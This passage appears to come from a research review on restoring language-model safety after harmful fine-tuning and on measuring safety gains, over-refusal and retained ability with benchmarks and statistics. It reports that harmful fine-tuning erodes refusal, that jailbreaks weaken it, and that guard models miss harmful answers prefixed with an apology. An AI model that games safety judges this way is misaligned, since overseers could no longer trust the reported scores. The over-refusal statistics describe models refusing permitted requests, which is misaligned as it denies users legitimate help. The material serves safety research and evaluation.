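| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

The repair reduced the models' SQL scores by at most 0.2 points. It worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. It also worked when the harmful data included a harmful answer to the same question used for the repair. Zhang and colleagues also repaired Llama 2 7B and GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

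The example came from a pool of 256 harmful prompts in 11 categories, with refusals written by Llama 2 7B. An optimisation procedure used harmful and task-specific data to search for the example that would bring the model's answers to harmful prompts closest to those of the original model, while keeping its answers on the new task unchanged.

However, the refusal may not need to be chosen carefully. Harmful training raised a Llama 2 model's attack success rate (ASR) to 95.2%, and three general refusals each reduced it to 0.3% or less. A refusal to give personal financial advice reduced it to 15.2%, and a refusal to write malware to 16.4%. One sentence about retirement savings can't teach a model which other requests are dangerous, so the model must have kept most of that knowledge through the harmful training.

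The tests of retained ability cover general knowledge, conversation and the new tasks, but not harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training for ten epochs on a short refusal could make the model refuse more of these harmless requests without affecting its SQL score.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the gradient of the loss on the safety example. For each weight matrix, they decompose the gradient G into simple parts:

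G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part changes the weights along one pair of directions, u and v, and σ is its strength. The share of the gradient's squared size in the k strongest parts is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If three parts have strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5, the first accounts for 9 / 10.25, or 88%, of the total squared strength. On Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest 20 parts accounted for 92%, in matrices with thousands of possible directions. An update built from only these 20 parts restored safety.

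The gradient from a general refusal also pointed in much the same directions as the average gradient over the safety pool, with an overlap between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. If most refusals push the weights the same way, one example can replace many.

Some of this pattern would appear with any short example. In a linear layer, each token contributes one product of two vectors to the gradient, so the gradient from a 40-token example has rank at most 40. The average gradient over a large pool of examples spans many more directions, which makes a high overlap with any one example more likely. Measuring the same quantities for an ordinary example, such as a recipe, would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety.

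Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if the loss has a similar low-rank structure and meets a standard condition for convergence, the number of training steps needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters. In line with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. The theorem covers how quickly a model fits the safety example, but it doesn't explain why the model then refuses hundreds of other requests.

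### Restoring and first teaching

The results for Mistral and Qwen suggest that the example mainly reactivates what a model had already learned. After six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, the repaired Mistral models had ASRs between 15.5% and 22.8%, and the repaired Qwen models between 9.1% and 11.6%. Each ASR was slightly below that model's original rate and far from zero. Safety after the repair depended much more on the model than on the kind of harmful fine-tuning. Mistral had little refusal behaviour to recover. Kim and Kim found that the same release complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark.

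Teaching a model to refuse for the first time takes more data. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 safety examples to make base LLaMA models substantially safer. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes starting even earlier, with refusal dialogues that are generated from harmful web text and added during pretraining. These dialogues cover many harms, including harassment, malware, fraud and invasions of privacy, because the model has had no earlier safety training.

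Restoring a fine-tuned model's safety may not require any training examples. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write the refusal direction of the original, safety-trained model into the weights of its fine-tuned version. In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, this reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%, while the direction computed from the medical model itself reduced it only to 25%.

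### Where the original labels did their work

Safety labels may teach a model to refuse prompts it can already recognise as harmful. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this separation. In all 18 pairs, however, post-training made the MLP layers, which process each token separately, push the output more strongly towards refusal words when the prompt was harmful. The last quarter of the network accounted for 23% of this effect before post-training and 64% after it.

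Other studies disagree about how much of the refusal mechanism exists before safety training. Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the corresponding base model, and concluded that safety training repurposes it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction computed from a base model has only a limited effect in the post-trained one. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the base and post-trained refusal directions in OLMo-3 7B and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

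These findings are compatible if a base model can represent harm without connecting it to a refusal. Post-training would then supply most of the connection, and the human labels used in it would have taught the model which recognised harms to refuse and how. SafeSteer and one-example restoration reuse that connection, so their small datasets add to the original labels rather than replace them. Kim and Kim point out that developers do not disclose their alignment data, so outsiders can't count those labels for most released models.

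### Harms that the original training missed

SafeSteer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ASR on SORRY-Bench, which shows that it can extend refusal to some requests the starting model answered. The starting model may have detected that these requests were harmful, but its tendency to refuse them was too weak. The extension is not reliable, since Llama-3-8B's ASR on the same test barely changed, from 17.3% to 17.1%.

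Strengthening refusal is unlikely to help when the model does not detect the harm. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened both the recognition of harm and the refusal response, while others mainly weakened the response. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal is therefore more likely to help against jailbreaks of the second kind.

Refusal may also depend on a narrower signal than moral judgement does. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's hidden states between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured the effect on both. Refusal responded mostly to a single harm direction, while moral judgement drew on a wider range of moral content. Such a model might judge an act to be wrong when asked about it, yet help a user carry it out. The result may not apply to all models, since Llama's refusals appeared to draw on broader moral content.

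Reusing a model's refusal behaviour can also carry over its mistaken refusals. Cao and colleagues' probes at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources in the original models, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Amplifying this signal could make a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

A direct test would be to leave one category of harm out of a model's original safety training, apply SafeSteer or the one-example repair, and measure ASR on that category. Researchers would need to control the model's safety data to do this. SafeSteer and *Safety at One Shot* both started with released models, so their results can't show whether the original training missed a harm or covered it only weakly.

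## Measuring the safety gain

SafeSteer's 100 prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 4.6% to about 1.5%. A fall of three percentage points can come from better behaviour, but it can also come from the choice of test prompts, a judge's mistakes or chance.

### What to test

A sound evaluation of a low-label method needs four kinds of prompt. Plain harmful requests show whether the model refuses when the danger is obvious. Adversarial requests disguise the same aims, for instance with fiction, code or a less common language. Requests from harm categories missing from the training data show whether refusal extends beyond the examples, a particular worry when there are only a few hundred. Harmless requests that look harmful reveal over-refusal.

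No single benchmark does all of this well. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven areas, including cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. An attack method turns each behaviour into test prompts, so HarmBench can compare attacks as well as models. Developers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviours, but not on the other 410 or anything equivalent to them in meaning.

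Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) focused more on balance in *SORRY-Bench*. They found only about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud in ten earlier datasets. Their benchmark has ten requests in each of 44 categories, and 20 variations of every request, such as slang, misspellings, persuasion, ciphers and translations. Developers can therefore report results separately for the categories that a small training set left out. Some categories are contentious. For example, most models answer requests for legal advice, and many people would want them to. This may be one reason why models trained with NSPO had an ASR of 17% to 20% on SORRY-Bench but below 3% on every other test.

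*OR-Bench* (2024) and XSTest measure over-refusal. *OR-Bench* uses the common definition, which counts a refusal as an error whenever a safe and plausible answer exists. In one borderline example, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful answers, with or without an attack | 400 text behaviours, 110 with images |
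| JailbreakBench | Resistance to jailbreaks | 100 harmful behaviours, 100 harmless ones on similar topics |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal across many categories of harm | 440 requests, 8,800 variations |
| XSTest | Over-refusal, with hand-written prompts | 250 harmless prompts, 200 harmful ones |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal, with machine-generated prompts | About 80,000 harmless prompts |

The choice of over-refusal test can change which training set looks better. After training on Less is Safer, Li and colleagues' Llama model refused 34.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 10.5% of those in FalseReject. After training on all of WildJailbreak instead, it refused 6.4% in XSTest and 48.7% in FalseReject. The process that produced the harmless half of Less is Safer was modelled on FalseReject's, which may explain part of its lower refusal rate on that test.

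### Combining safety and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, the best possible score, but is useless. Less extreme cases are common. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with SAVeR² but without harmless prompts, it responded safely to 99.0% of harmful prompts but refused 47.7% of harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced those figures to 96.1% and 22.3%, but a comparison based only on ASR would favour the model trained without them.

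Like Mu and colleagues in their work on rule-based rewards, Li and colleagues combine the two rates in an F1 score. Following the developers of WildJailbreak, they call its two parts recall and precision:

recall = 1 − average unsafe rate

precision = 1 − average over-refusal rate

F1 = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision)

A model that refuses everything has a precision of zero and therefore an F1 of zero, and so does a model that answers every harmful request. Two imaginary models show what happens in between:

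| Model | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | 30% | 98% | 70% | 81.7 |
| Permissive | 30% | 2% | 70% | 98% | 81.7 |

The scores are identical, although the permissive model answers fifteen times as many harmful requests. F1 gives both kinds of error the same weight, which few developers would do. The same problem arises with real models. The Llama model that Li and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts had an F1 of 60.3 and an unsafe rate of 2.1%. Another, trained only on harmless prompts that look harmful, had a higher F1 of 77.0 but an unsafe rate of 27.4%. Anyone who reports an F1 should also report the two rates behind it.

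The name "precision" is slightly misleading, because in statistics it means the share of refused prompts that were harmful, which depends on the mix of prompts. For the cautious model, that share would be 77% with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but 27% with nine harmless prompts for every harmful one. The version in the F1 formula doesn't change with the mix, so it is easier to compare across tests.

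Both rates also treat every answer as either acceptable or not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) evaluates models that may give a partial answer, such as general information without operational detail. The test set was about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, divided into benign, malicious and "dual-use", where the user's intent is unclear. A model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and the unsafe ones for severity.

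The severity ratings measure how much harm a model's unsafe answers could do, which ASR does not. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from OpenAI's o3 could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

### Judge error

All of these rates depend on a judge, and the easiest kind to build is one that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Xie and colleagues' definition of the task rules out phrase matching, because an answer counts as harmful if it gives substantial help, even after an opening refusal, and as a refusal if it provides nothing useful, even after an opening "Sure". Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the classifiers in earlier studies failed on simple cases like these. With phrase matching, even the maximum length of the answers could change ASR by up to 30%. Results from papers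 with different judges are therefore hard to compare.

Language models do better as judges. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgements and fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters on some of them. The fine-tuned models' judgements matched human judgements more than 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o's did.

But a trained judge can also learn to treat an apology as a sign that an answer is harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models on answers that people had labelled harmful, inserting a sentence of refusal and leaving everything else unchanged. The most vulnerable model, WildGuard-7B, changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful answers when they began with "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." Irrelevant sentences, such as one about the capital of France, had almost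 no effect.

The guard's training data explains the mistake. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful", so the guard was never trained on a refusal followed by harmful content. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers were much less vulnerable. Llama Guard 3, whose training data is not public, also made the mistake. Its 8-billion-parameter version changed its verdict on 6.4% of harmful answers when one of three refusals came before the answer and on 10.6% when the refusal came after it. On a second dataset, the figures were 12.2% and 23.9%.

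This kind of error is especially damaging in evaluations of safety training, because the training itself makes apologies more common. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of test prompts, and training only teaches it to apologise before giving them. WildGuard-7B recognised 67.4% of the original harmful answers, so it would report an ASR of about 13.5% before training. If the apology hides another 37.7% of the harmful answers, the guard recognises only 29.7%, and the reported ASR falls to 5.9%. The score has more than halved, and the model is exactly as harmful as before. (The example ignores safe answers that the guard wrongly flags.)

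### Human checks on automatic labels

Researchers can check a judge by having people label some of the same answers. Sun and colleagues did this for both of their judges. GPT-4o's grades, which supplied the training rewards, matched people's labels 90% to 94% of the time. Llama Guard's grades, which were used in the final safety tests, matched people's labels for 89.3% of the starting model's answers and 99.0% of the trained model's.

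The higher score, 99.0%, is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy. The annotators labelled every sampled answer from the trained model safe, so a judge that called everything safe without reading it would have scored 100%. The labels are good evidence that the sampled answers were safe. Comparing them with Llama Guard's verdicts also shows that it rarely flags a safe answer, but not how often it misses a harmful one.

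Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, makes the difference clear:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the judge and human labelers, corrected for chance (κ), was 0.79 for the starting model, which had some responses labeled safe and others unsafe. Sun and colleagues do not report κ for the trained model because people labeled all of its responses safe. In that case, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so κ is zero however good the judge is. Sun and colleagues also caution that their checks do not rule out systematic bias in the graders.

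Yuan and colleagues also had people check the whole comparison. Three to five reviewers assessed the answers to each of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe and 85% of o3's, a difference in the same direction as the automatic result. Because the reviewers applied their own standards, their ratings are also a check on the policy, but a disagreement could come from either a judge's mistake or a different idea of harm.

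### Separating the reward from the test

The model that supplied the training reward should not be the only judge of the result. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are harmful and the reward judge detects four out of five of them. If training eliminates every kind of harmful answer that the judge detects, the true rate falls to 6%, but the rate measured with the same judge falls to zero. This gap appears even if the model doesn't learn to exploit the judge's errors, and it grows if the model also learns to produce harmful answers that the judge misses.

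Mazeika and colleagues therefore recommend judging with a classifier that was not used in training. Sun and colleagues follow this practice, as do the NSPO and Self-MOA papers. But a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Feng and colleagues found the refusal shortcut in guards from several developers, so two guards could miss the same answers.

A small human-labelled sample can correct the score. Suppose a guard reads 1,000 answers and flags 60, for a reported ASR of 6%. People check all 60 and find that 48 are harmful. They also check a random 200 of the 940 unflagged answers and find six harmful ones, or 3%. The estimated number of harmful answers is

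48 + 0.03 × 940 = 76

so the corrected ASR is 7.6%. The uncertainty is considerable, because six cases in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 6.4%. The corrected ASR could therefore be anywhere from 6.1% to 10.8%. In this example the guard found 48 of about 76 harmful answers, or 63%, which is realistic. The nine guards that Feng and colleagues tested recognised 62% to 81% of unmodified harmful answers in their main test set.

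The sample of unflagged answers has to be random, as in an audit of AI labels, so that it can include the guard's confident mistakes. People also need to check answers from both the starting checkpoint and the trained model, because a correction based on the starting checkpoint may not be accurate for the trained model.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of possible requests. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

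(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 100 prompts, p is 2.95%, so a perfect score still allows a true rate near 3%. The limit is roughly 3/n for n prompts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. One SORRY-Bench category has ten requests, so a perfect score on it still allows a rate of 26%, which seriously limits tests of an unseen kind of harm.

Small differences between low rates need the same caution. Three harmful answers in 100 are compatible with true rates from 0.6% to 8.5%, so NSPO's improvement on JailbreakBench with Qwen, from 3.0% to 0.7%, could be due to chance. Its improvement on HarmBench, from 13.8% to 0.5%, is far too large for chance to explain.

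A comparison is more sensitive when both models answer the same prompts, because only the prompts with different outcomes matter. Suppose training makes eight harmful answers safe and two safe answers harmful. If training had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. The result therefore suggests that training improved safety, but it is not strong evidence.

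### Phantom Gains

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how a small test can produce a false alarm. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems and checked whether this had made it less likely to refuse harmful prompts. On ten prompts, the refusal rate fell by ten percentage points, which matched earlier reports that fine-tuning erodes safety but was equivalent to only one prompt. The drop disappeared when they tested 50 prompts.

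The researchers then ran the 50-prompt test three times on the same stored models, with four answers per prompt. They had trained one model on solutions that reached the known correct answer, and the other on solutions that agreed with the majority of its own attempts. The table shows the percentage-point change in refusal rate from before to after training.

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
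|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority solutions | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The fall of 11.5 points was statistically significant, but the model had not changed between runs. A team that had run the test only once might have published the result. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real change is smaller than about 11 points, so there could be no effect or one large enough to matter. Their judge searched the first 400 characters for refusal phrases, so it would have counted a polite evasion without such a phrase as compliance.

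Fifty prompts with four answers each give 200 answers, but these are not 200 independent observations. If a model refuses a request for malware once, it will probably refuse the same request again, so the second answer adds little information. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If the model always gives the same verdict on a prompt, ρ is 1, the design effect is 4 and the 200 answers are worth only 50. Xu and colleagues measured design effects between 1.8 and 2.8, so their 200 answers were worth between 71 and 111 independent ones. The standard error was 4.4 to 5.7 points, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 if they had ignored the problem.

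The test needs more prompts, since more answers per prompt would not have helped much. A design effect of 2.8 implies a ρ of 0.6, so even an unlimited number of answers to 50 prompts would provide no more information than about 83 independent answers (50/0.6). Variations of one request are probably correlated too, so SORRY-Bench's 8,800 variations contain much less information than 8,800 separate requests would.

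Repeated answers are instead useful for estimating how often a persistent user would succeed. If a model refuses one request 128 times in a row, the true rate of compliance could still be 2.3%. At that rate, a user who tried 100 times would have a 90% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Researchers can also measure the noise directly by testing the starting checkpoint twice. Xu and colleagues did this on 200 mathematics problems, with the model set to pick the most probable token at every step. This setting, which HarmBench also uses, should in principle always produce the same answer. Yet 15 of the 200 verdicts changed between runs of the starting checkpoint, mostly because the server batched requests differently, which slightly alters the arithmetic. A safety gain no larger than the difference between two such runs is not evidence that the model became safer.

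Results also vary between training runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated the majority-solution training with three random seeds, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. More test prompts can't reduce this variation, so a developer also has to train the model several times.

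## Measuring retained mathematics, code and instruction following

In the SAVeR² paper, Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax on reasoning as the drop in score from the starting model, or zero if the score did not fall. The measured drop depends on which tests the researchers choose, how they run them and how many questions they ask.

### What the common tests score

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Test size | Main weakness in late 2026 |
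|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct final number in a school mathematics problem | 1,319 | Too easy |
| MATH | Correct answer to a competition problem | 5,000, or a subset of 500 | Becoming easy for reasoning models |
| HumanEval | A short program that passes its tests | 164 | Too small |
| LiveCodeBench | A program that solves a recent contest problem | 400 or more, depending on the release | Very hard for small models |
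| IFEval | Compliance with instructions that a program can check | 541 | Ignores the quality of the answer |
| AlpacaEval | A judge's preference over a reference model's answer | 805 | Weak reference model in the version used here |

GSM8K barely distinguishes between good models because they already score near the maximum. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and every version scored between 95% and 99% on GSM8K. After safety training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.4 points lower on GSM8K than the untrained model with a safety prompt, but 4.3 points lower on the 500-problem MATH subset, at 92.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points on MATH and none on GSM8K. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on GSM8K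 and almost none on MATH, so neither test can safely replace the other.

A test can also be too hard. Llama3-8B-Instruct solves only 5.7% of the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, so its score could fall by at most 5.7 points, even if it lost all ability to solve them.

Safety fine-tuning also harms some abilities more than others, so a team that checks only one benchmark can miss most of the damage. When Mou and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights on safety data, its MATH score fell from 71.2% to 60.4%, but its HumanEval score fell only from 80.9% to 79.7%. In the study of orthogonal gradient projection, Sun and colleagues found that plain safety fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score from 67.3% to 57.1%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only from 71.1% to 70.0%.

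### Checkable instructions and preferred answers

IFEval and AlpacaEval measure different kinds of instruction following. A typical IFEval prompt requires an answer of at least 300 words or one without commas, and a program checks only whether the model complied, so a dull or mistaken answer can pass. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares two answers to an ordinary request and picks the better one. It may choose a fluent answer that ignores a word limit, and such judges also tend to choose longer answers. A model that becomes terser after safety training could therefore lose comparisons even if it follows instructions just as closely, so researchers should report average answer length next to the win rate.

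NSPO projects safety updates away from directions that general text uses, and SafeSteer distils a model's own refusals. Both papers rely on AlpacaEval to measure instruction following. Neither lists IFEval among its tests, so their results don't show whether the models still follow precise instructions.

Both papers also use Alpaca-7B, an early open model from 2023, as the reference. The win rate is

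win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / comparisons

Modern models beat Alpaca about 95% of the time, and their answers can get noticeably worse and still win. A small drop in a win rate this high may therefore reflect a larger loss of quality than it appears to.

### NSPO's scores

Niu and colleagues report the following scores, in per cent, for the two models they trained with NSPO. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions.

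| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

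Qwen's scores hardly changed, apart from a rise on OlympiadBench. The largest drop was Llama's on AlpacaEval, where its win rate fell by 2.92 points. Llama lost about 54 of 805 comparisons with Alpaca-7B, up from about 31. The paper's text gives the largest drop as 2.67%, which doesn't match its table.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of the size of this drop. The starting checkpoint's win rate of 96.15% corresponds to a lead of 3.22 points over Alpaca, and the trained Llama's 93.23% to a lead of 2.62. If the formula held exactly, the trained model would win only about 36% of direct comparisons with its starting checkpoint. This estimate is a long extrapolation from a few dozen lost comparisons, some of which may be unnecessary refusals. Researchers could easily run the direct comparison, which would be far more sensitive than comparing each model with Alpaca.

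### SafeSteer's averages

To evaluate SafeSteer, Li and colleagues averaged scores on MMLU, AlpacaEval, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. They ran most of these tests at both temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and temperature 1.0, where it samples from its full distribution.

| Model | Temperature 0: before | Temperature 0: after | Temperature 1.0: before | Temperature 1.0: after |
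|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.68 | 71.39 | 71.31 | 71.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.90 | 69.17 | 68.53 | 67.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.61 | 62.86 | 60.08 | 55.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.64 | 63.18 | 60.21 | 60.05 |

At temperature 0, the largest loss is 0.75 points. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3.2-3B loses 4.45 points on average, and some abilities decline more. Its MATH score fell from 35.4% to 23.8% and its HumanEval score from 47.0% to 40.2%, while its GSM8K score fell by less than a point. Training may have left the model's most probable solutions intact but made mistakes more likely whenever it sampled a different token. Users often run models with some sampling, so testing only at temperature 0 is not enough.

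An average can also hide losses. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose slightly at temperature 0 because its GSM8K score went up by 2.4 points, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 95.96% to 93.98%.

Li and colleagues also trained the same models with NSPO. Their Llama-3-8B kept an AlpacaEval win rate of 95.84%, which seems to contradict the fall that Niu and colleagues reported, but its average attack success rate also stayed at 3.75%. A model that training barely changes will retain its abilities, so a retention score means little without the safety gain from the same run.

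### When the protected examples resemble the test

NSPO chooses its protected directions using 1,000 general examples from GSM8K, a dataset of LeetCode programming problems, and AlpacaFarm, the project whose evaluation set became AlpacaEval. LiveCodeBench also takes some of its problems from LeetCode. Three of the seven tests therefore measure abilities that these examples cover.

The description of the sample does not specify whether the GSM8K examples came from the training or test split. If a third of the sample came from GSM8K and was drawn at random from both splits, it would include about 50 of the 1,319 test problems (4%), too few to explain the result by themselves. But even if the sample contained no test problems, the training problems have the same style and difficulty. A good GSM8K score therefore shows that NSPO protected performance on text similar to the sample, but doesn't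 show how it affected other kinds of text.

Most scores on MMLU, SuperGPQA, MATH and OlympiadBench held up, which is better evidence of retained ability because these benchmarks were not sources for the sample. But all four use exam questions, and two are mathematics benchmarks. A more demanding check would use tasks very different from the protected examples, such as translation or reading comprehension. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which RLHF reduced both abilities.

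It is hard to guess which abilities a given sample will protect. In the orthogonal projection study, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for safety several times, changing only the reference examples. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions.

| Reference examples | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no safety training | 3.33% | 64.33% |
| None | 0.79% | 57.30% |
| Helpful answers | 1.16% | 58.04% |
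| Truthful answers | 3.70% | 62.85% |
| GSM8K problems | 3.44% | 60.63% |

Examples of truthful answers preserved instruction following much better than examples of helpful answers, which barely preserved it. Examples of school mathematics preserved factual recall. Because the examples that protect an ability may not be the ones that seem most relevant to it, only a test of each ability can show whether it was retained.

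### The same model with different scores

Before any safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 81.65% on GSM8K in the NSPO paper and 70.35% in the SafeSteer paper, although the weights and benchmark are the same. This 11.3-point gap is more than thirty times the change that Niu and colleagues measured after training.

A GSM8K score depends partly on how a program finds the answer in the model's text. Strict matching accepts a number only in a prescribed format, while flexible matching accepts a suitable number anywhere in the text. Niu and colleagues used strict matching and put five worked examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues used flexible matching for this model because strict matching gave abnormally low scores. Their score was still lower than Niu and colleagues' despite the more lenient rule, so other settings, such as the worked examples or the chat template, must account for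 the gap.

Some differences between studies are even larger. On the 500-problem version of MATH, the untouched Qwen model scores 71.2% in the study by Mou and colleagues and 24.8% in the SafeSteer paper. On MMLU, the untouched Llama 3.1 8B scores 54.5% in the study by Mou and colleagues and 71.1% in the orthogonal projection study. When Mou and colleagues fine-tuned this Llama model on safety and general data, its MMLU score rose to 63.4%. The model had probably become better at giving answers in the expected format, since the orthogonal projection study measured a higher score without this fine-tuning.

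Scores are therefore comparable only within one setup. SafeSteer's GSM8K score for Qwen rose after training, to 72.7%, but comparing it with NSPO's 82.0% would make it look as if SafeSteer had lowered the score by nine points. The starting checkpoint and the trained model need the same prompts, template, temperature, length limit and scoring program. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong also helps, since a change in format can look like a loss of ability.

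### Setting a tolerated loss

Many papers compare scores before and after training, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that the model kept its abilities. This reasoning is faulty because a small test will usually miss a real loss, so using fewer questions makes it easier for researchers to reach the conclusion they want.

A better method is to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, for example two percentage points. Researchers then calculate a confidence interval for the change and claim retention only if the whole interval lies above −2. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Niu and colleagues include such a tolerance, ε, in their formal statement of the problem:

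performance after training ≥ performance before training − ε

But their results give only scores and standard deviations, with no test against a stated tolerance.

HumanEval shows how much data such a test needs. In the SafeSteer results at temperature 0, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 92.07% to 90.85%, or from 151 solved problems to 149. Both models attempted the same 164 problems, so a paired comparison is possible here too. The paper doesn't report the individual results, but suppose they were as follows:

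| | Solved after | Not solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 144 | 7 |
| Not solved before | 5 | 8 |

With seven problems lost and five gained, the calculation is

difference = (gained − lost) / n = (5 − 7) / 164 = −1.2 points

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n = 2.1 points

The 95% confidence interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −5.4 to +2.9 points. The change is far from statistically significant, since a split at least as uneven as seven to five would occur 77% of the time if training had no effect. But the data are also compatible with a loss of more than five points, so the model fails a test with a tolerance of two points. It would still fail if it had lost two problems and gained none, because the interval would extend to about −2.9.

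If the same share of problems changed and the scores came out equal, researchers would need about 700 problems to narrow the interval to two points either side of zero. They would need about 1,440 to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss when nothing has been lost. HumanEval on its own has too few problems to rule out a modest loss of coding ability, though it can rule out a large one.

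The same approach gives a clearer reading of NSPO's table. Niu and colleagues describe the uncertainties in it as standard deviations over three runs, but several of them closely match the standard error expected from the number of test questions. For Qwen on GSM8K, for instance, √(0.8165 × 0.1835 / 1,319) is 1.07 points, exactly the figure they give. If the figures are standard errors, and the two scores are treated as independent because the paired results are not available, the changes for Llama have these 95% intervals:

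| Test | Change | 95% interval | Within a two-point loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.15 | −1.1 to +0.8 | Yes |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | −2.4 to +4.4 | Not shown |
| AlpacaEval | −2.92 | −5.3 to −0.6 | Not shown, and probably a real loss |

Llama's GSM8K score went up, but this test can't exclude a loss of slightly more than two points. A paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval and might resolve this uncertainty. The AlpacaEval interval excludes zero, but with 14 comparisons in the full table, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a change this large by luck.

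The tolerance also has to suit the test. Llama lost 0.7 points on OlympiadBench, but that was 12% of the problems it could solve. Qwen starts at 3.3% on SimpleQA, so a two-point tolerance would let it lose more than half of its correct answers. For scores this low, researchers should set the tolerance as a share of the starting score or choose an easier test.

Mou and colleagues label any relative change under 2% "No Loss". But they apply this threshold to the measured change without a confidence interval, so some results with this label are also compatible with larger losses.

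### Losses in reasoning models

Safety training can also disrupt a reasoning model's chain of thought. In *Safety Tax* (2025), the first of two training stages improved models' reasoning but made them less safe, and the second restored their safety but made their reasoning worse. Of the two safety datasets used, the one that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more, according to the 2025 survey.

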